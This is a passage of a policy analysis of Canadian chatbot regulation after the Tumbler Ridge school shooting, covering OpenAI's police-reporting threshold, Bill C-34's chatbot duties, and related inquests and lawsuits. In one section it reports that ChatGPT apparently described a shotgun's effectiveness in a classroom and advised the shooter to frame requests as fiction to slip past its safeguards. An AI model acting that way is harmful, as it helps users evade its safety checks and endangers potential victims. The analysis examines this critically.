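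Geist could answer that he proposed regular reports, not a short passage in a blog post. The passage did not explain how reviewers interpreted "imminent" or how often they used the rule, and a regular report would have given journalists and members of Parliament something to question. That is a fair reply, but the numbers would have to be more detailed than the annual totals he suggested. For example, OpenAI gave a figure of more than 200 referrals without a breakdown, so a reader cannot tell how many involved Canadians, how many cases reviewers considered and rejected, or whether police found a real danger.

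Brian McQuinn, who co-directs a centre on AI and conflict at the University of Regina, made a more useful request. He told Q107 that he wanted data on people whom chatbot and social media companies had removed for threatening to harm themselves or others, and on whether anyone had followed up. In the illustrative example above, a regulator could use those figures to see whether reviewers were clearing 99% of false alarms or 90%, and what they were missing. Companies could supply the data on removals, but only the police know what came of a report, so a useful disclosure law would have to cover the police too.

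### Putting chatbots under an online harms regulator

The memo that Owen and Hayes sent to ministers on the day of the OpenAI meeting proposed more than disclosure. They wanted a regulator that could make companies explain their thresholds and improve them. Companies would have to assess the risks their chatbots posed, including violence, self-harm and the exploitation of minors, and publish plans to reduce them. The law would set standards for chatbots that talk to children, and the regulator could punish companies that did not comply.

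They saw reports to police as a last resort, so they wanted the regulator to look at how a company designs and tests its chatbot. They agreed with OpenAI that over-reporting could hurt young people, but did not think one company should decide how much harm to accept from reporting too much or too little. They wanted the law to set the conditions, with public oversight.

They also understood why the government, afraid of provoking the United States, had hesitated to regulate American companies during a trade dispute. But they argued that Canada already applies safety standards to imported medicines, cars and food without singling out American products. The argument is strong in principle but less reassuring to a minister worried about retaliation, because Washington can object to a rule that treats every country's companies alike, as it did with the digital services tax.

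Geist thought the Online Harms Act was the wrong law for chatbots because it was designed for posts that reach large audiences. The advisers who spoke publicly disagreed. In April Laidlaw said she did not see how the government could bring back online harms legislation without dealing with a technology "facilitating some of the most harm to vulnerable adults and children". Lianna McDonald, who runs the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, said it would be "short-sighted" to leave chatbots out, and Owen also wanted them included, according to rdnewsNOW's *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots* (2026). The article quotes only some of the eleven advisers, so it doesn't show that they all agreed.

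The Conservatives were closer to this option than their opposition to Bill C-63 might suggest. Rempel Garner had introduced a bill in 2025 that covered AI platforms, and she told Osman that her party wanted companies to owe their users a duty of care. But she did not want a government body deciding when to open people's private information, and her bill gave that decision to a judge. The two approaches are compatible, because a regulator can examine a company's procedures and aggregate figures without reading anyone's conversations, and a judge can decide the few cases where the regulator needs to see them.

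The weakness of a regulator is that it works slowly and would not handle individual threats. It would only check whether OpenAI had a sound system for handling them. Companies would still decide what to do about each user, under closer supervision. The government chose a version of this option in June 2026. Critics who thought companies should not make those decisions at all needed a different option.

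### An independent body to assess threats

Bélisle-Pipon proposed taking the decision away from companies. A company that found a very worrying conversation would refer the case to a public body staffed by professionals trained to assess threats. Bélisle-Pipon thought these professionals would be better than engineers and content moderators at telling violent fantasy from intent, and could respond without immediately sending armed police. The body would be subject to public law, and Parliament would set the threshold for referrals.

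Canada already has a similar system for banks, which report suspicious transactions to the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC), a federal agency that decides what to pass on to police. Diab discussed the comparison and accepted that a threat agency could reduce overreporting and make the decisions more accountable. But the agency would still receive fragments of conversation without the context of the person's life, and companies would still have to scan private chats to supply them.

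The objection about scanning is especially awkward for Bélisle-Pipon because his proposed agency would depend on companies monitoring their users. In his March article, he criticised governments for allowing such monitoring instead of regulating AI systems, which he called "surveillance substitution". His plan also included testing and auditing how chatbots respond to people who describe violence. Those measures would make the plan less one-sided, but the agency would still be part of a system for watching users.

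The objection about context is easier to answer. Parliament could let the agency check police records and firearms licences, and perhaps speak to health services. Its staff would then know far more than OpenAI's reviewers did in June, but they would also hold files that combined people's private conversations with their medical and police histories. Many of those people would have done nothing wrong. In the illustrative example, a company that sent every flagged user to the agency would give it about 10,000 such files a year.

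Even so, this option suited the known facts of the Tumbler Ridge case better than the others. In June 2025 some OpenAI staff were worried about a user who did not seem about to attack, and the company could ban her, call the police or do both. An agency could have looked further, found the hospital stays and the guns, and asked a mental health team to follow up for months. In an emergency the company would still have to call the police directly, because going through the agency first could waste hours. The agency would also need enough mental health workers to take its referrals, and a town as small as Tumbler Ridge may not have them.

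### Relying on the companies' promises

OpenAI offered its first written commitments two days after the February meeting, sooner than any Act could have changed its practice. Diab thought the government should build on this by negotiating similar agreements with the other large AI companies and bringing police and mental health experts into their work. Companies and experts could adjust voluntary standards as they learned which warning signs mattered, without making technology companies official predictors of crime. He added that the main failure in Tumbler Ridge may have been in mental health care, which chatbot rules would not fix.

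On 28 April OpenAI made at least some of its new policy public. It said reviewers send cases with signs of serious real-world harm for deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. When conversations show an imminent and credible risk to others, the company wrote, "we notify law enforcement". This is firmer than its August 2025 post, where it said only that it "may refer" such cases. The Canadian AI Safety Institute was looking at OpenAI's protocols by then or soon afterwards, according to CTV News' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*.

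Bélisle-Pipon wrote that OpenAI had agreed to make the same decision alone, only more aggressively, and called the result "the same unaccountable architecture with a faster trigger". He thought the company was doing what any company would do without regulation, offering enough to relieve the political pressure while keeping its freedom, and he did not accuse it of bad faith. He argued that if Ottawa accepted the deal, other companies would cite it as a precedent and the chance to pass a law would fade.

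The record so far gave him some support. OpenAI would not give the date of its new criteria and did not specifically confirm the review of old cases that Solomon had announced. At the end of May, Giansante wrote that the company had yet to provide its plan for meeting its commitments. None of this shows that OpenAI broke a promise, but the government could not easily have found out if it had, and could not have fined the company for it. In February, OpenAI was also the only company that had made such promises, so a user it banned could move to a competitor that had made none.

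Public trust in businesses was also low. Osman reported that in a survey for the federal privacy commissioner about a year earlier, 40% of Canadians believed that businesses respected their privacy rights, and 62% believed the government did. The survey asked about privacy in general and did not measure how people would feel about reports to police, but it suggests that Canadians would rather not leave decisions about such reports entirely to companies.

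Promises worked best as a stopgap. They let OpenAI start reporting more cases while ministers decided what to do, and experience with those cases could have helped officials write a better law. They were a poor choice only if ministers used them as a reason to delay the law, which is roughly what had happened with the voluntary AI code of 2023.

### Did other countries require reports?

Owen and Hayes also argued that Canada had become "the clear laggard among its peers". They pointed out that Britain and the European Union had regulators that could investigate large platforms, and that even some American states had passed laws on chatbots. In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had generated huge numbers of sexualised images of women and children without consent. Owen and Hayes wrote that the affair led to investigations across Europe and Asia but showed that Canada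 had no way to enforce such rules.

They were broadly right about regulators, but they overstated the contrast. Canada's Privacy Commissioner opened an investigation into xAI and Grok, although he had no power to fine the company. They also called Canada the only G7 country without a digital safety regulator or online harms law. The United States had no such federal regulator either, and they acknowledged in the same memo that federal platform rules there had stalled.

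Of the foreign laws that came up most often, only the EU's Digital Services Act contains a general duty to report threats of violence. Article 18 applies to hosting services, which store user-provided information at the user's request. If such a service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of someone, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities in the country concerned. The duty covers past, ongoing and likely future crimes.

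That threshold is lower than OpenAI's because it requires a suspicion that a crime is likely, but not that it is imminent. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so Article 18 applies to what a company learns from a complaint or its own voluntary checks. This comes close to the narrow duty Laidlaw was looking for.

It is uncertain whether Article 18 covers chatbots. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text does not mention them. ChatGPT stores what users type and lets them return to it, which looks like hosting. But a company can argue that its service mainly generates answers and that storing the conversation is incidental. Even if Article 18 covers chatbots, it would have applied in this case only if OpenAI's reviewers suspected that Van Rootselaar was likely to commit a crime. Some of them may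 have suspected this in June 2025, but their leaders apparently did not.

Britain's Online Safety Act would have helped less. It requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and it provides for reports of child sexual exploitation and abuse to the National Crime Agency, but it contains no general duty to tell police about a user who threatens violence. As passed in 2023, the Act covers search engines and services on which users can encounter one another's content, so a chatbot that only talks privately with its user could fall outside it.

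California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies directly to companion chatbots, meaning systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also tell a state office each year how many referrals they made, a limited version of what Geist wanted. People harmed by an operator's violation of the law can sue. But the Act covers danger to the user and does not require anyone to warn the police about danger to others.

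Vincent Paquin, a psychiatry professor at McGill University, suggested that Canada copy a different California law, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the state. Q107 pointed out that the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. The Tumbler Ridge attack, which killed eight people and injured at least 25 others, would have fallen below that threshold.

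## What Bill C-34 would require of chatbot companies

On 10 June 2026 Miller introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It revives most of Bill C-63's platform rules, leaves out the hate crime provisions and adds separate rules for AI chatbots. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, describes it as one of the first Canadian statutes to place safety duties directly on chatbot operators. The government chose a regulator and disclosure from the options discussed in the spring. The bill would require chatbot companies to explain how they decide whether to call the police, but it would not require them to make the call.

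The bill would enact two statutes. One, the Digital Safety Act, contains the companies' duties. The other would create a new version of the Digital Safety Commission, with three to five members, to do the work that Bill C-63 had divided among three bodies. The chatbot rules are sections 48 to 58 of the Digital Safety Act in the first-reading text, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026).

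### Which chatbots the bill covers

An AI system must meet five conditions to count as a chatbot service. It communicates over the internet, and people in Canada can reach it through a public website or app. It converses in ordinary language and gives human-like answers that are not fully scripted. It also "is capable of being used" over several exchanges to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy.

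That last condition depends on what a chatbot can do, not what its maker built it for. Geist pointed out that every general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier sessions would meet it, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He thought this left the definition without clear limits. A chatbot built to answer questions about tax returns might also act like a friend to a lonely user who kept talking to it. The cabinet could exempt systems that "exclusively" serve a purpose listed in regulations, but no list exists yet.

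Defining chatbots by their main purpose would have been worse for a case like Tumbler Ridge. Bill C-63 defined social media by its primary purpose, so it did not cover ChatGPT. If Bill C-34 covered only chatbots whose main purpose was companionship, OpenAI could have argued that people mostly use ChatGPT for work and study. Van Rootselaar was using a general-purpose assistant, which Bill C-34 would cover because its definition includes the word "capable".

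The blogger arcanistzed complained in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the definition was too narrow. It does not clearly cover AI plush toys and learning robots, because a child talks to the device and not to a website or app. A toy that works through a phone app might qualify, but one that connects to the internet by itself probably would not. The bill would let the cabinet extend the duty to protect children to other online services, but those too must be websites or apps.

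To be covered, a chatbot must also have a minimum number of users, which the cabinet would set later. The cabinet could add a smaller chatbot if satisfied that the chatbot posed a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. Hannaford (2026), in a report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group in Calgary, cites Geist's estimate that the bill leaves about 50 important questions to the cabinet or the Commission. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada supported the chatbot rules but thought their effect would depend heavily on such details, according to rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026).

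The complaint resembles the one about AIDA, whose central term was undefined when members first debated it. It is weaker against Bill C-34, because a member of Parliament can read the definition and be almost certain that it covers ChatGPT, even though nobody knows what the minimum number of users will be.

### Harmful content and harmful behaviour

Section 49 would require a chatbot company to take "adequate" measures to reduce the risk that its chatbot will communicate harmful content to a user. Harmful content has the same seven categories as in Bill C-63, with a broader definition of terrorist content. The categories include realistic AI-made nude images of identifiable people who have not consented, so the section would cover the kind of image that Grok produced in January 2026. Section 50 would allow the Commission to prescribe particular measures by regulation. Both sections deal with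 what the chatbot produces, so a user's violent message would not by itself put the company in breach.

Section 53 deals with how the chatbot behaves. The company would have to reduce the risk that it will:

- pose as a human being or otherwise hide that it is an AI system
- pose as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and give advice on which a user might reasonably rely
- manipulate users into an emotional attachment that may lead them to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality
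- encourage self-harm, suicide or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone

The Commission could add other types of behaviour by regulation. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, told the Canadian Press that Ottawa would need to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. The item on emotional attachment covers some of this, but a chatbot can endorse a user's bad idea without the user becoming attached to the chatbot.

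The word "encourage" could prove too narrow in a case like this one. In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published what it presented as Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the chatbot vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to present her requests as fiction to get round its safeguards. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quotes the chatbot as writing "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it". The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) noted that the magazine did not disclose its sources, so the account needs some caution.

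If the account is accurate, a regulator might treat the friendly tone of that advice as encouragement. A description of what a shotgun does is harder to classify that way, because it helps a would-be attacker without urging the attack. The definition of content that incites violence has the same limit, since it requires active encouragement or an active threat. The definition of terrorist content does cover instruction and training, but only for violence with a political, religious or ideological purpose. On this reading, a chatbot could coach a school shooter who had no such purpose without breaking either section, as long as it never urged the shooter on. The Commission could close the gap by adding practical help with violence to the list in section 53.

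arcanistzed also objected that sections 49 and 53 give no test for "adequate" measures. The matching section on social media has one. It directs the Commission to consider how well the measures work, the size of the service, what the company can afford and whether the measures discriminate. A small company that builds a chatbot on another company's model can change its instructions and filters but usually cannot retrain it, so holding it to OpenAI's standard would be unfair. The bill partly answers this elsewhere. A company that proves it took proper care is not liable, and the Commission must consider ability to pay when it sets a fine.

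A second difference between the chatbot and social media rules, which has had less attention, is in how they protect expression. The main social media duty does not require measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression", and the age-check rules contain the same protection. The chatbot sections lack it, though Parliament could add it by copying one sentence. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* nonetheless says that nothing in the Act would require such limits. Chatbot users have some protection because the Commission must take freedom of expression into account when it writes regulations and guidelines, but companies are not told to do the same when they decide for themselves what section 49 requires.

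### The crisis intervention duty

Section 51 addresses users like Van Rootselaar more directly than any other part of the bill, and Geist called it the legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge. It applies when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must then immediately end the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is open at that moment, and lets the user deal with a person.

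The threat need not be imminent or credible, and the user need not name a victim. In those respects the duty starts much earlier than OpenAI's referral threshold. Expressing suicidal thoughts triggers the duty even if the user doesn't intend to act on them, but violent thoughts trigger it only if the user expresses an intention to act. This is probably because people have many more innocent reasons to write about killing others than about killing themselves. However, it means that a user who spends days describing shootings would not trigger the duty without expressing an intention to commit violence.

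The section does not specify how long the interruption must last or whether the user can continue the conversation once the chatbot has shown a phone number. It also does not require the company to check whether the user contacted anyone. Suicide lines are an obvious referral for suicidal users, but the bill gives no example of a service for someone who wants to shoot other people. Hannaford asked whether the RCMP might count as one.

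Geist thought the duties on chatbots were "reasonable obligations", similar to those in California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions. Bill C-34 gives chatbots their own rules, which partly meets his objection to using the Online Harms Act for them. His remaining objections were to the definition and to how much the bill leaves to regulations.

### Would section 51 force companies to monitor and report?

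The Justice Centre thinks the bill should not pass. Its vice-president, Luke Neilson, argued in the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that a company would have to examine every conversation to find the ones covered by section 51. He argued that users who knew this would avoid asking about terrorism, crime or their own mental health, and that companies facing large fines and unclear rules would pass too many conversations to the police.

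Neilson is right about the examination. Under section 12, nothing in the Act requires a company to search proactively for "harmful content", and the government relies on this to say that the bill does not impose general monitoring. But a user's statement that they intend to kill someone is not necessarily harmful content as the bill defines it, so section 12 does little to limit section 51. The exemption for private messaging does not limit section 51 either, because it covers social media and other online services but not chatbots.

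How much this matters depends on what the examination involves. A chatbot already processes every message to answer it, so a company could train the model to recognise a statement of intent and stop, without any employee reading the conversation. OpenAI already goes further by having staff read some flagged chats, as CP24 reported, though it has no legal duty to do so. Section 51 would therefore change less for ChatGPT's users than Neilson suggests. It would change more for users of chatbots whose makers do not scan conversations.

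The Justice Centre could have made a stronger argument from the record-keeping rules. A company would have to keep the records needed to show that it is complying, which would probably include some record of interruptions. The Commission's inspectors could demand those records without a warrant. The Commission would have to keep any conversations it received confidential only if the company had agreed with the user to keep them confidential, and even then it could disclose them in the public interest. A clause keeping conversations confidential in every case would remove much of the worry.

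The claim about over-reporting is weaker. Section 51 requires the chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service. Hannaford and Neilson both describe it as requiring companies to refer conversations to these services, but the company need not send the conversation to anyone. A company could be fined for failing to interrupt a conversation, but it has no duty to call the police. A cautious company would therefore interrupt too many conversations. In the earlier illustrative example, the software would wrongly cut off about 10,000 people. That would annoy them and might drive away some who needed to talk, but it would do much less damage than 10,000 police visits.

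Companies might still report more users for other reasons, such as bad publicity or fear of a stricter law. Hannaford also raised a constitutional objection, citing Supreme Court of Canada rulings that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in electronic messages. In one, *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Court held that police needed a warrant to get a subscriber's details from an internet company, even if the company was willing to hand them over. The police had asked for the details in that case, so a company that reports a threat on its own initiative is in a different position, though the difference is smaller if a government body has told it when to report.

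### What companies must disclose about calling the police

Section 17 of Bill C-34 would require the Commission, a government body, to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what information it should give and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The section does not mention imminence, although the Commission could add it when describing the circumstances for notification. Before issuing the guidelines, the Commission would have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, and explain to the Privacy Commissioner why it had rejected any of his recommendations.

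The guidelines would not be binding. A company can be fined for breaking the Act, a regulation or an order, but not for ignoring a guideline. The Commission could not use an order to enforce the guidelines, because it can issue orders only to make companies comply with the Act. A family suing an AI company could still cite the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though a judge would first have to accept that the company owed the family a duty of care.

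Section 58 would require each chatbot company to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission, covering a period set by regulation. Much of the plan would concern the chatbot itself, including the risks the company found, the measures it took, how well they worked and what its own research showed. The plan would also have to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify police, so a company could lawfully report that it had none. A company that did notify police would have to give the number of notifications, the agencies and the circumstances.

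The company must also publish the plan, but with parts removed. The public version must never describe the circumstances in which police received a notification. It must also omit any other details about notifications, possibly including their number, that might prejudice an investigation. The company may withhold trade secrets and confidential technical or commercial information, and it could try to use that exception for its reporting criteria. OpenAI would find this difficult for its basic threshold, which it has already published, but it might succeed with its detailed instructions to reviewers.

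Geist welcomed the choice of transparency over compulsory reports. The bill gives him most of what he wanted, but it would require a company to count only the cases it sent to police, not those its staff considered and rejected. The number of rejected cases would be most useful for judging a company's threshold for contacting police. The Commission could require that number by regulation, since the Commission may add to the contents of the plan.

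### The penalties

The Commission could fine a company for breaking any of these rules, and a court could impose a larger fine for defying an order, obstructing the Commission or misleading it. Both maximum fines are well below those in Bill C-63.

| Maximum, whichever amount is greater | Bill C-63 (2024) | Bill C-34 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine imposed by the Commission | 6% of global revenue or $10 million | 3% of global revenue or $10 million |
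| Fine imposed by a court | 8% of global revenue or $25 million | 5% of global revenue or $20 million |
| Covered ChatGPT | No | Almost certainly |

For a company with global revenue of $20 billion, the Commission's maximum fine would fall from $1.2 billion to $600 million. For a company with revenue below about $167 million, the maximum is $10 million under both bills. The new percentages match those in the 2021 plan. Geist suspected that the government had softened the penalties to avoid another trade fight with the United States, which had already called platform regulation an irritant. That is plausible, but he offered no direct evidence for it.

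The fines would still be large enough to matter, because each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored section 51 for a month could face about thirty violations. Comparing the fines with those in Bill C-63 is also a little misleading for chatbot companies, because that bill would not have fined them.

### The June 2025 account under these rules

If Bill C-34 and its regulations had been in force when OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's account, ChatGPT would have been a regulated chatbot. Section 51 would then have applied if she had expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone.

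The public evidence does not settle whether she expressed an intention. Mother Jones (2026) and the Wall Street Journal described her messages as scenarios involving gun violence, which are not statements of intent. If she also presented her requests as fiction, a company could reasonably have concluded that she had expressed no intention. On a broader reading of the section, people can express an intention indirectly, and several days of such messages may do so, especially if they included details of a real school or real guns. Some OpenAI employees apparently read the messages similarly.

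OpenAI's finding that it saw no "credible and imminent planning" does not show whether the user expressed intent either, since intent can come before a plan. The chat logs may show that. The company would probably have set its software to react to more than plain statements of intent, because it could have been fined for missing one but not for interrupting too often. So ChatGPT might well have broken off the conversation even if the law did not require it.

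It would then have had to direct her to a crisis service staffed by people. She could have ignored the referral. She had already been in contact with mental health services, and nothing known about her suggests that a phone number would have made a great difference, though it might have helped on a day when she was willing to talk. Section 51 would have applied again on her second account, because it depends on what a user writes, regardless of who they are. But the bill does not expressly require companies to find banned users who return.

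The bill's minimum age of 16 would not have applied to Van Rootselaar, because she was 17 at the time and because it covers only social media accounts. Miller said there was no such limit for chatbots because they were an "evolving playing field". Van Rootselaar would still have counted as a child, which the bill defines as anyone under 18. Chatbot companies would have to build in protections for children that the Commission would specify, and these could include parental controls. If the Commission had required an alert to parents when a child's conversations turned violent, her mother might have learned of the messages and locked up or removed the guns. But nobody has written such a rule, and it would have worked only if Van Rootselaar had given her real age and linked her account to her mother's.

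The Commission would have known OpenAI's threshold and how often the company had used it, but probably not about this account. OpenAI made no notification in June, so the account would not have appeared in the count of notifications, and a safety plan may not contain personal information. An inspector could have demanded the file but would have needed a reason to do so.

One of the employees who wanted to call the police might have provided that reason. Section 66 lets a company's staff write to the Commission and have their identity kept confidential. Submissions must concern harmful content, the chatbot's harmful behaviour or the company's compliance with its duties, which do not include reporting threats. An employee could have complained that ChatGPT failed to interrupt the user, but a complaint that executives had refused to call the police would have been harder to fit into those categories.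 The bill also does not expressly require the Commission to pass an employee's warning to police.

OpenAI would therefore not have had to call the police. It could have read the Commission's guidelines, decided that they did not cover the case or that it disagreed with them, and closed the account as it did. The guidelines might still have changed the result. If they had advised reporting a serious risk that was not imminent, the employees who favoured a report could have cited an official standard, and executives would have had to explain, at least to themselves, why they were departing from it. Of everything in the bill, the guidelines seem the most likely to have led to a call in June 2025, but only if they set a lower threshold for reporting than OpenAI's own test and the company chose to follow them.

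### Whether reporting could become compulsory later

Section 52 may allow the Commission to require reports to police without another Act. It would oblige companies to take "any measures" that the Commission prescribes by regulation for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or others. Telling the police is, in the ordinary sense of the word, a measure for dealing with a user who threatens violence, and one purpose of the Act is to reduce the risk that chatbots pose to people other than their users. No court has interpreted the section, so this reading is an inference from the text.

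The rest of the bill suggests that the Commission could not impose a duty to notify police by regulation. Section 17 expressly addresses police notification and provides for guidelines. The bill would also require companies to disclose their criteria for notifying police, "if any", which makes little sense if the Commission could impose criteria. The Commission would have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner before issuing guidelines on notifying police, but the bill does not specifically require either consultation before the Commission makes a regulation under section 52. It would be strange if a binding duty to hand over private conversations needed fewer checks than a recommendation to do so.

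A company that challenged such a regulation would therefore have a good case and could also make a Charter argument. A narrower regulation, requiring a trained person to review each case where a user expresses violent intent, would be much more likely to survive a court challenge. Even a valid reporting rule would cover only users who had expressed such intent, so it might have missed Van Rootselaar.

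The bill's own route to mandatory reporting is slower. Under section 128, the minister must have the Act reviewed by the third anniversary of the day that section takes effect, and every five years after that. (Geist called it a five-year review, but the first would come sooner.) The review must produce a report that describes how companies notify police of threats, analyses how well this works, based on consultation with the RCMP, and recommends whether Parliament should make notification compulsory. The minister must present the report to Parliament within a year of finishing the review. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the review, and the cabinet decides when section 128 takes effect, so a recommendation could easily come four or more years after royal assent. Parliament would then have to pass another bill to make notification compulsory, unless section 52 turned out to be enough.

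The reviewers would also need evidence that the safety plans might not provide. The RCMP can tell them what became of the reports it received, but to find out whether companies are missing dangerous users, they would have to see the cases that companies considered and did not report. The Commission would have to start collecting data on those cases years before the review began.

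## Action outside Bill C-34: AI strategy, privacy law, British Columbia and the courts

British Columbia had asked for a binding national threshold for reporting threats, but Bill C-34 offered non-binding guidelines. In a Government of British Columbia news release, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, called the bill "a promising step" but said it fell short of that request. She promised to keep pressing for "clear, enforceable expectations" and wanted the provinces involved in the drafting.

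Sharma found two of the province's other requests to Ottawa in the bill: design standards suited to children's ages and a body to make platforms comply. She was worried about how long they would take to come into force.

British Columbia may not have needed to wait for the federal government to make AI companies call the police. The province already requires hospitals to tell police when they treat gunshot and stab wounds, so a provincial duty to report would not be new. The legislature could also have rewritten the emergency exception in its own privacy act, turning a permission to disclose into a duty. An AI company could have argued that such a law intruded on criminal law, which is a federal power, and the province might have struggled to collect a fine from a firm in San Francisco. A provincial rule would also have gone against Premier David Eby's request for a single national threshold.

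In 2024 British Columbia's government proposed a law to help it recover public costs from companies whose products harm people's health. It put the bill on hold after social media companies agreed to work with the province on online safety. Reviving the bill might have made it easier to sue OpenAI, but would not have set rules for when companies must report a user.

### The inquest

In March 2026 the province's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest into the nine deaths, including Van Rootselaar's. The BC Coroners Service cited public discussion of mental health and possible gaps in support. The inquest would examine how the mental health and public safety systems work together and how the killer got guns, according to CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest* (2026). JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*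 adds that it would also examine AI's role.

Baidwan set no date. According to West Coast Now's *Coroner’s Inquest Ordered Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting* (2026), he said the investigation would "take as long as it takes" but would not join the backlog of other cases. He also said its terms of reference were as wide as anyone could want.

This broad scope is useful because the value of a report from OpenAI would have depended on what police and doctors did with it. An inquest can question the officers who visited the home and the people who treated Van Rootselaar. Questioning the OpenAI staff who reviewed the account will be harder, since a coroner in British Columbia cannot simply summon witnesses from California. The jury can recommend a reporting rule, but it cannot impose one or find anyone legally responsible for the deaths.

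### Federal strategy, privacy law and police access

Solomon had expected to publish his national AI strategy by January 2026, but it was still unpublished in May, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. A strategy cannot oblige a company to report a threat, so it could affect a case like this only by committing ministers to a law or paying for people to handle the reports. The priorities Solomon had set in 2025 were mostly economic.

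Ottawa also began reviewing the Privacy Act that spring. The Act covers federal bodies, including the RCMP, but not OpenAI. It therefore affects what happens to a report once police have it. If companies start reporting many more users, most of whom never meant any harm, the rules on how long police keep those files and who else sees them will matter a good deal.

PIPEDA is the privacy law that applies to companies, and the government tried to reform private-sector privacy law with Bill C-36 of 2026. The emergency exception is the most relevant part of such a reform here. Parliament could make the exception easier to use by extending it to serious dangers that are not yet emergencies, or by dropping the requirement to notify the reported person in writing. Either change would reassure a company that wanted to call the police but was worried about privacy law. Companies could still choose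 not to report unless Parliament changed "may" to "must" in the exception.

Bill C-22, the federal bill on lawful access (the powers police use to get data from companies), deals with the stage when police are already seeking someone's data. In June 2025 no officer was asking OpenAI about Van Rootselaar, so stronger powers to demand her records would have gone unused. After the shooting, the RCMP obtained a court order for the records under existing law. Faster access could help an officer who has received a short tip from a company and needs to read the whole conversation, but it would not make the company contact police in the first place.

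### The privacy commissioners

On 6 May 2026 the federal Privacy Commissioner and his counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta reported that their joint investigation of ChatGPT had found that OpenAI broke Canadian privacy laws. The federal commissioner had opened the case in April 2023 after a complaint, not in response to Tumbler Ridge, though the timing of the report suggested a link and Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* presented the two stories together. His office examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT when the case opened.

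The investigation was about how OpenAI handled personal information. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), Commissioner Philippe Dufresne linked this to the "massive collection of data" behind AI. Such findings push a company to collect less data and share it more carefully, but give it no reason to tell the police more.

Teresa Scassa, who studies privacy law, thought the report showed how hard Canada's outdated laws make things for both companies and regulators. But she wrote in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that one of the main changes in the lapsed Bill C-27, an exception to consent for a company's "legitimate interests", would have been awkward to apply to OpenAI. Passing that bill would therefore not have settled the matter. She also saw signs of strain in how the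 commissioners work together. BetaKit found it unclear what OpenAI still had to do to resolve the complaints in Alberta and British Columbia.

British Columbia's commissioner, Michael Harvey, also opened an investigation that does concern the shooting. His office asked OpenAI for information, then ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI challenged the order in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The commissioner's office announced the challenge on 27 October, and its *Newsroom* listed no outcome by 1 December.

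This investigation could show how OpenAI's staff understood the law when they decided not to report the account. If they believed privacy law prevented them from reporting it, the commissioner could say whether they were right, which would guide other companies. But he could not turn the exception into a duty to report, which would require a new law or a court ruling that the duty already existed.

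### Who is suing OpenAI

Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala survived gunshot wounds to the head and neck, sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in March, as Patriquin reported in *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* (2026). In late April, families of seven people killed or injured in the attack, including Maya, sued in California.

According to NPR (2026), the families suing OpenAI in California claim that the company should have reported Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, and that the product was defective because it neither challenged her nor directed her to real-world help. They also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack, Bond reported.

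Mediation failed. Eby said OpenAI had walked away from it and called that inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 2 September, thirty more people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, sued in federal court in San Francisco. Eby blamed the new suits on the failed mediation and said the province would join the litigation if it could do so without hindering the families.

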